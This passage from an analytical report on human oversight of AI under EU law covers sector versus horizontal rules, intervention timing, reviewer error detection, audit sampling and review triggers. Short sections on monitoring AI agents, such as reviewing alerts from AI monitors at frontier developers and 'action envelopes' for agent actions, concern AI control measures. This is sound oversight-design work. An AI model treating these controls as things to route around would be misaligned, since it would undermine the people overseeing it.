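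Testing can still be useful. Thirty hazards are enough to expose a supervisor who misses half of them, and the experiments with radiologists and coding agents suggest that failures can be that large. A test is worthwhile where safety depends on someone noticing a problem, while a checklist is enough for physical features such as a stop button. Regulators could also require less testing for a robot in a fenced zone than for one that shares an aisle with people, because the fence protects people even if the supervisor misses a hazard.

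A new Article 60a lets member states allow manufacturers of Section B products to test high-risk AI in real-world conditions before sale, under a plan agreed with the authorities. The tests are meant to check whether the systems meet Articles 8 to 15, so trials can assess machines against Article 14 even where it does not directly apply to them. The framework must ensure a high level of protection, which presumably rules out staging hazards with real bystanders, but dummies could be used instead.

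### One horizontal rule or many sector rules

Industry groups such as DIGITALEUROPE, which represents technology companies, favour putting AI requirements into sector law. Civil society groups have tended to defend a single horizontal law. The dispute has continued beyond machinery, because the EU is also considering proposals to stop the Act from applying directly to medical devices.

Industry's better argument is that sector regulators understand the specific risks. The people who write machinery rules know what happens when a robot stops halfway through a lift, and EASA knows how pilots lose track of what an autopilot is doing. The general requirement to be able to stop a system is even harmful in parts of robotic surgery, as noted in the guidance on medical devices. Nearly all of the precise rules on the timing of oversight, from five-second alerts to ten-second takeover requests, come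 from sector law, and none so far have come from Article 14.

The argument about duplicated work is less convincing. The Act already makes its requirements part of the normal product assessment for everything in Section A, yet EUROGIP expects that machine manufacturers will, in principle, no longer need separate assessments under two laws. The lawmakers' reasons are also hard to reconcile. One recital describes the Act as complementing product laws "without duplicating them", while another justifies moving machinery because the two might overlap. Some duplication surely exists in documentation and quality management, but the recitals give no figures, so it is unclear whether there was enough to justify removing machinery from the Act.

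Sector rules can add work for suppliers. A company that sells the same person-detecting camera to makers of lifts, robots and cars will have to follow the AI Act for the lifts, machinery law for the robots and vehicle law for the cars. If each law requires a slightly different alert, the company may need three versions of the camera.

A horizontal law also protects interests that a sector may overlook. Machinery law is mainly about health and safety, and the new delegated acts will add "health and safety requirements", while Article 14 also covers fundamental rights. If a robot's camera records which workers take long breaks, a machinery inspector might not object because nobody is physically hurt. Data protection law would still apply, as would the AI Act if the employer used a separate AI system to evaluate the workers. But the person overseeing the robot would have less reason to look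 for such misuse.

The EU can combine general and sector law, although much of the disagreement is about choosing between them. A general law can set the minimum, for instance that a competent person must be able to intervene in time, and sector law can specify how many seconds that means for a forklift. Article 2(13) comes close to this, because it removes a general requirement only where a sector law already offers equal protection. For machinery, however, the EU removed the general requirements first and gave the Commission two years to replace them.

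The order matters more for medical devices than it did for robots, because device law relies on Article 26 of the Act to make hospitals monitor their AI. If the EU moved medical devices to Section B on the same terms as machinery, hospitals would lose that duty before it took effect. Lawmakers could avoid this by first writing a monitoring duty for hospitals into device law.

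## How to set frequency, scope and human involvement

Anyone writing an oversight rule for a new field needs to know how quickly an error causes harm, whether anyone can undo it, and how many decisions the system makes. The table compares fields on these points and shows how the law or common practice arranges oversight in each. The times and volumes are rough because errors within one field vary widely.

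| Field | Time to harm | Can people undo it? | Volume | Frequency | Scope | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic trading | Under a second to minutes | Only by trading back, often at a loss | About 1,500 trades a second at Knight | Continuous | All trading | Trader and independent monitors |
| Automated lane keeping | Seconds | Not an injury | Constant | When the car asks | Situations the car cannot handle | Driver, who takes over |
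| Driverless vehicles | Seconds | Not an injury | Constant | When the vehicle or a passenger asks | Problems and proposed manoeuvres | Remote supervisor, if there is one |
| Reading scans | Minutes to years | Sometimes | Up to hundreds of images a week per radiologist | Usually before each report | Nearly every scan | One or two radiologists |
| Insulin pumps | Minutes to hours | Partly | Up to 288 adjustments a day | On an alarm, and every three months | Dangerous readings, then summaries | Patient or carer, then clinician |
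| Face recognition | Minutes | Partly | Few matches among many faces | Each match, from December 2027 | Matches only | Two people, with possible exceptions for police |
| Air passengers | A day or more | Partly | 0.59% of passengers flagged in 2019 | Each hit | Hits only | Staff of a national unit |
| Credit scoring | Seconds to weeks | Often, if someone acts soon | High | Before the decision or on request | Single decisions | Someone who can change the result |
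| Platform work | Hours to days | Partly | Few suspensions, many job offers | Each suspension, and an evaluation at least every two years | Suspensions singly, wider effects together | A person decides; some workers' representatives help evaluate |
| AI agents | Seconds to hours | Usually, but not a leak | Thousands of actions in a long task | No general rule | Often only risky actions | Usually the user |
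| Autonomous machinery | Seconds | Not an injury | Constant | On an alert, from January 2027 | Dangers and stoppages | Supervisor, who can stop the machine |
| Aviation, under EASA's proposed levels | Seconds to minutes | Not a crash | Varies | Continuous at level 2, on an alert at level 3A | Every action, then selected decisions | Pilot, controller or remote operator |

When harm can happen within seconds, a machine usually has to act before a person can. People approve individual results mainly when there are few results and an error would be serious, as with face matches and account suspensions.

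However, similar risks do not always lead to similar rules. A courier whose account is blocked and a borrower who is refused a loan can both lose something important within a day, but a person must decide whether to block the account, while a lender may sometimes automate the refusal. The rules also depend on whom lawmakers most want to protect, which cannot be decided by formula.

### Is there time to intervene?

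A person can prevent a harm only if:

**time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to harm**

If the left side is longer, an automatic limit has to act first. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on catastrophic risk, describes a similar sequence in which people detect, understand, decide and intervene, but notes that the steps can overlap and that people can act before they have a full explanation. At Knight Capital, staff searched for the fault while the orders continued. A rule requiring them to disconnect first and investigate later would have shortened the time to decide.

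The times in the condition should be realistic. The operator in the Tempe crash had 0.2 seconds of warning, while drivers in takeover experiments needed 2.7 seconds on average, so no training could have made that alert useful. The average is too optimistic for a rule, because many people are slower. It would be safer to use the time within which, for example, 95% of overseers respond during ordinary shifts, including night shifts.

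Overseers may also be busy with an earlier alert. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI developers measure how long staff take to review and fix a problem after an AI monitor correctly flags it. The agents keep working in the meantime, and during a surge of alerts the review could come too late to help.

Delays begin well before staff are fully occupied. Suppose alerts arrive at random and one reviewer takes two minutes on average to handle each. In a standard queueing model, an alert waits an average of eight minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and 38 minutes at 95%. A company that must respond within ten minutes therefore has to leave its reviewers some idle time, even though managers may see it as waste.

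If people cannot keep up with a system, a company can sometimes slow it down. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) suggests reducing the speed or scope of a system's decisions to match what its supervisors can handle. A bank could hold refusals for a few hours with little harm to most applicants, but a car cannot delay braking.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, proposes that an accountable person decide in advance which actions the machine may take at its own speed. This "action envelope" contains only actions that the organisation can reverse soon enough, and people audit them afterwards. Any other action waits for approval, and if it cannot wait, the machine may not take it.

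That last condition would be useful in a sector rule because companies could not cite urgency as a reason to skip approval. But it works only where doing nothing is reasonably safe, which rules out critical parts of robotic surgery.

Late intervention can still help where harm builds up over time, as it did at Citigroup. In such cases a rule can link the automatic limit to people's reaction time:

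**maximum rate of loss = tolerable loss ÷ time people need to stop the system**

If staff need ten minutes to react and the firm can tolerate a loss of €1 million, the limit has to keep losses below €100,000 a minute. A firm wanting a looser limit would first have to show that its staff could react faster.

### How overseers detect errors

An overseer who has enough time may still miss an error. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) analyse this with signal detection theory, which describes how people make judgements from uncertain evidence. The theory separates sensitivity, or how well a person can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, from the response threshold, or how much evidence of an error the person needs before challenging an output.

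More information may help reviewers tell errors from correct outputs. Only telling them to be stricter will mostly lower their threshold for challenging an output, so they will catch more errors but also challenge more correct outputs.

To measure sensitivity, testers need the hit rate, which is the share of errors that the reviewer challenges, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs they challenge:

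**sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)**

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Reviewers who catch 60% of errors and wrongly challenge 10% of correct outputs have a sensitivity of 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.53. Reviewers who catch 90% and wrongly challenge 40% have exactly the same sensitivity, so they catch more errors only because they are more willing to challenge outputs.

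*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that a test that counts only the errors people catch rewards them for being suspicious. The paper recommends mixing in statements that are surprising but true and scoring how often people wrongly change them. Overall accuracy can't replace the rates of errors caught and true statements wrongly changed, because if 1% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything unread is 99% accurate.

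The best threshold depends on the base rate, meaning how common errors are, and on what is at stake. In the same paper's formula:

**best threshold = (share correct ÷ share wrong) × (stakes of a correct output ÷ stakes of an error)**

The stakes of an error are the benefit of catching it plus the harm of missing it. The stakes of a correct output are the benefit of leaving it alone plus the harm of wrongly challenging it. A threshold of 5 means that reviewers challenge an output when the evidence is at least five times as likely for a wrong output as for a correct one.

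If 1% of outputs are wrong and the stakes are equal, the best threshold is 99, so reviewers should rarely challenge an output. Reviewers who catch 60% of errors and wrongly challenge 10% of correct outputs have a threshold of about 2.2, which would be right if an error mattered about 45 times as much as a correct output. That weighting may be reasonable for a missed cancer, but hardly for a bad film recommendation. A regulator that sets a target for catching errors is also deciding how many false alarms people must accept.

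The AI system can also shift the threshold. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes an analyst who compares evidence about a suspect. A "match" recommendation from the system can change how much evidence the analyst considers sufficient. Two designs may then have the same overall accuracy but produce different kinds of mistakes, and a regulator who looked only at accuracy would miss the difference.

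Unfair outputs are harder to score than inaccurate ones. Langer and colleagues point out that someone must first choose a standard of fairness, because without one nobody can count the errors a reviewer missed. A rule that told lenders to "detect unfair refusals" would be hard to test unless it specified what makes a refusal unfair.

### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a public office uses a system that makes 10,000 decisions a day, of which 1%, or 100, are wrong. Reviewers spend two minutes on each case they review, catch 60% of the errors in those cases and wrongly challenge 10% of the correct decisions.

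| Daily arrangement | Staff hours | Errors found | Correct decisions challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 333 | 60 | 990 |
| Review everything with a lower threshold | 333 | 90 | 3,960 |
| Review 1,000 flagged cases that contain 70 errors | 33 | 42 | 93 |
| Review a random sample of 300 | 10 | About 2 | About 30 |

Reviewing every decision takes about 42 people working eight-hour shifts. They challenge 1,050 decisions a day, and only about one challenge in 18 is justified. If each challenge automatically reversed the decision, the office would correct 60 errors and create 990 new ones. A challenge should therefore lead to a second review by someone with more time or better information. At ten minutes each, the second reviews would take another 175 hours a day.

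Improving the system makes this worse. If only 0.1% of decisions were wrong, the same reviewers would find six errors among 1,005 challenges. They would probably also become less attentive, because almost every decision they reviewed would be correct.

Flagging is much more efficient, if it works. The table assumes that software can flag a tenth of the cases and that these contain 70 of the 100 errors. The reviewers then find 42 errors, 70% of what a full review finds, in a tenth of the time. But nobody looks at the other 9,000 cases, which contain 30 errors, so the office still needs to review a random sample of those cases to check whether the flags keep working.

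Reviewing a random sample has a different purpose from approving cases. A sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one error, but this tells the office little because it already knows that some decisions are wrong. Because these reviewers miss 40% of errors, their chance of finding at least one is about 84%.

Checking whether the system has become worse is more useful. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2%, the office needs about 800 cases, assuming that the auditors judge every case correctly and that it uses a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the office counted the quick reviewers' challenges instead, the same change would raise the challenge rate only from 10.5% to 11%, and detecting it would take more than 23,000 cases. A few careful auditors therefore measure the error rate better than a large team of hurried ones.

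At a more careful 20 minutes per case, 800 cases take 267 hours, or about seven people working for five days. If the office spread the cases evenly over those days, checking 160 a day, and tested each day's results separately, it would notice the doubling on only about one day in five. More frequent reviews help only if the office combines the results or increases the sample.

If reviews take place every five days, about 500 wrong decisions stand until the next review, or 1,000 if the error rate has doubled. That delay may be tolerable for decisions that people can still correct. It probably isn't for payments to fraudsters, so these need a check before the money is paid, even if the random sample shows excellent results on average.

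### Does adding a person improve the result?

The worked example suggests that a person can make a good system worse, and experiments support this. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed differences in *g*, roughly a number of standard deviations.

People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but adding a person reduced performance when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54).

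Two tasks from one of the included papers illustrate this. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are better at knowing when to trust the AI.

These averages are limited evidence about oversight. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. That is much more like a loan officer using a credit score than a trader who can stop automated trading. The results also varied widely between experiments, most of which measured average performance. An overseer who slightly reduced average accuracy could still be worthwhile if they prevented a rare disaster.

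Later work only partly changes this conclusion. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction in studies from 2022 and 2023. But in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), who also conducted the 2024 analysis, found a similar pattern for generative AI in an almost entirely new set of studies. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35).

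The second result uses only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the agreement with the earlier analysis makes it unlikely that better AI has solved the problem.

The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This finding is exploratory, and the link may have other causes. The finding fits the idea of giving different evidence to two people reviewing a face match. A rule that gives the overseer a separate question may be more promising than one that asks for a second opinion on the same question.

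Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) raise a stronger objection to the pessimistic reading in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. A typical study had one session, about 30 cases and no practice, so participants had little chance to learn to recognise when the machine was wrong.

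When the AI explained its output and participants also received feedback, people and AI together tended to do better than the better of either alone (*g* = 0.3, although the range of plausible values includes zero). With explanations but no feedback, they did clearly worse (*g* = −0.31). No study varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap. The results are still a good reason to tell overseers how their past decisions turned out, which the lending professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had asked for. A lender could check whether its refusals were right by granting a few of the loans it would normally refuse.

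People are also poor at noticing that a system is getting worse. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants, more than a third of them final-year medical students and the rest doctors, to classify 40 heart recordings with an AI system. They told participants the system was 96% accurate, but its accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0% in the last ten, where the sound and picture did not match.

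The participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly. Half of the participants had to record their own answer before seeing the AI's, but this did not protect them overall. In the final block they did worse than the others (52% against 65%). This weakens the case for having people record their own answer first, which many researchers recommend, at least if they can still change it after seeing the AI's. The experiment compressed the decline into 40 cases and gave no wider information about the patients, so results in a clinic might be better or worse.

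Participants increasingly doubted themselves when the AI disagreed with them, but their first answers were still useful because their accuracy did not decline. A hospital that compared doctors' first answers with the AI's could have seen the disagreements grow, even if no single doctor noticed. Schlicker and colleagues also suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy doctors to detect such malfunctions.

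### What a better interface can do

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* tested in real work whether a better screen could fix these problems. For three months, eight university tutors read records of conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor commented on at least five conversations a week. All had the expertise to teach the subject and found the workload manageable.

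The tutors complained that the work was repetitive, that they could not see whether their comments changed anything, and that they felt little connection to the students. In the ninth week, the researchers added five features, including a filter for choosing conversations, a page for sharing interesting cases with other tutors, and an inbox with feedback on their comments. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' earlier comments.

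The tutors liked the filter and the sharing page most, but they remained unsure whether their work mattered because their later comments did not continuously change the assistant. The researchers conclude that an interface cannot compensate when an overseer's interventions do not affect the system's behaviour.

The tutors also needed a standard for a good answer, which an interface could not provide. Some gave contradictory comments on similar conversations and asked for a shared standard. Langer, Baum and Schlicker describe the same problem in theory for unfairness. A rule on human involvement should therefore specify who sets the standard, because otherwise each reviewer will set their own.

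If reviewers use the popular filter for monitoring and choose the conversations that look most interesting, their sample is no longer random, and they may miss an ordinary but frequent error. An employer could assign part of the sample at random and let reviewers choose the rest.

The study covered eight tutors and about three weeks of the new interface, so it can show only what these overseers experienced. It did not measure whether they caught more errors. It is useful mainly because it followed people through a whole semester, whereas most experiments last about an hour.

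### Fixed numbers, outcome targets or triggers

EU law already sets some fixed numbers, such as five seconds for a trading alert, two people for a face match and two years for a platform's evaluation. Such numbers are useful because an inspector can check them. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

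A fixed number can also be wrong for many of the companies that must follow it. A monthly sample of 800 cases suits an office that makes 10,000 decisions a day but not a small lender that makes 20. Numbers tend to measure effort rather than results. Citigroup's alerts, for example, appeared within six seconds, but nobody acted on them. Fixed numbers work best for machines and for time limits that are much the same everywhere, such as how soon an alert must reach a supervisor.

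Outcome targets address this weakness by measuring whether oversight works. They would fit the EDPS's definition of effective oversight, which is human involvement that has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. A rule could require reviewers to catch 80% of planted errors while challenging at most 10% of correct outputs, and let each company decide how to meet those targets.

The lawmaker first has to decide what counts as success. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding goals: the human takes over when the system fails, the human detects the system's errors, and the human and the system together achieve better results than either could alone. A driver who takes over when a lane-keeping system fails meets the first goal, even if they drive no better than the car. Requiring every overseer to meet the third would be unreasonable, because human-AI combinations in the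 meta-analyses did not meet it on average.

Companies may also meet targets by planting errors that are easy to spot, so an outside body should choose the errors. Small tests measure hit rates imprecisely. If a reviewer catches all five planted errors, the observed hit rate is 100%, but a standard correction for small samples lowers the estimate to 92%.

Rare harms are even harder to measure. If one decision in 10,000 causes a disaster, a sample needs about 30,000 cases for a 95% chance of including a disaster. By the time the sample reached that size, the office would have learned about the disaster in some other way. For such harms, a rule has to rely on limits set in advance and on investigating near misses.

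Triggers start a review after an event such as an update, an incident, a change of staff or a measurable drift in the results. Suppose an update doubles the number of wrong decisions in the worked example from 100 to 200 a day. If the office reviews its system every 30 days, it will discover the problem after an average of 15 days and 1,500 additional wrong decisions. If the update triggers an audit that takes five days, there will be about 500 additional wrong decisions, or about 50 if the new version handles only a tenth of the cases until the audit is complete.

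Rules that use events to trigger reviews also need to set a maximum interval between reviews, as the Platform Work Directive does, because people may miss the triggering event. For example, the applicants may change while the software stays the same.

People must also agree beforehand on what happens when a trigger fires. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues for writing stop rules before anyone is under pressure. Otherwise, an office that discovers a rising error rate just before a deadline will be tempted to wait for more data.

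For the office in the example, a sector rule could combine all three:

- A person decides unclear cases, and those that nobody could later reverse, before the decision takes effect.
- Independent auditors carefully check 800 random decisions every month and after every update.
- A new version handles at most a tenth of the cases until the auditors have finished.
- If the auditors find 13 or more errors, where about eight would be normal, the office returns to the previous version or pauses the system, and reopens the affected decisions.
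- Reviewers regularly take a test that includes both planted errors and correct cases, and learn how they did.

A monthly audit would take 267 hours, about 4% of the time needed for a quick review of every decision over 20 working days. It would miss a doubling of the error rate about one time in five and raise a false alarm roughly every year and a half. A legislator who found this too lax could require a larger sample and would know roughly how many hours it would take.

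Small organisations could not follow such a rule on their own. An employer with 100 decisions a day would need eight days to collect 800 cases, and more than six weeks of one person's time to check them. The provider could combine results from many customers, since Article 72 of the AI Act will require it to collect performance data anyway. Forty such employers would need to contribute only 20 cases each. A problem at one employer might still not be visible in the combined figures, for example at a hospital whose applicants more often have foreign qualifications. Each employer would therefore also have to investigate its own complaints and unusual results.
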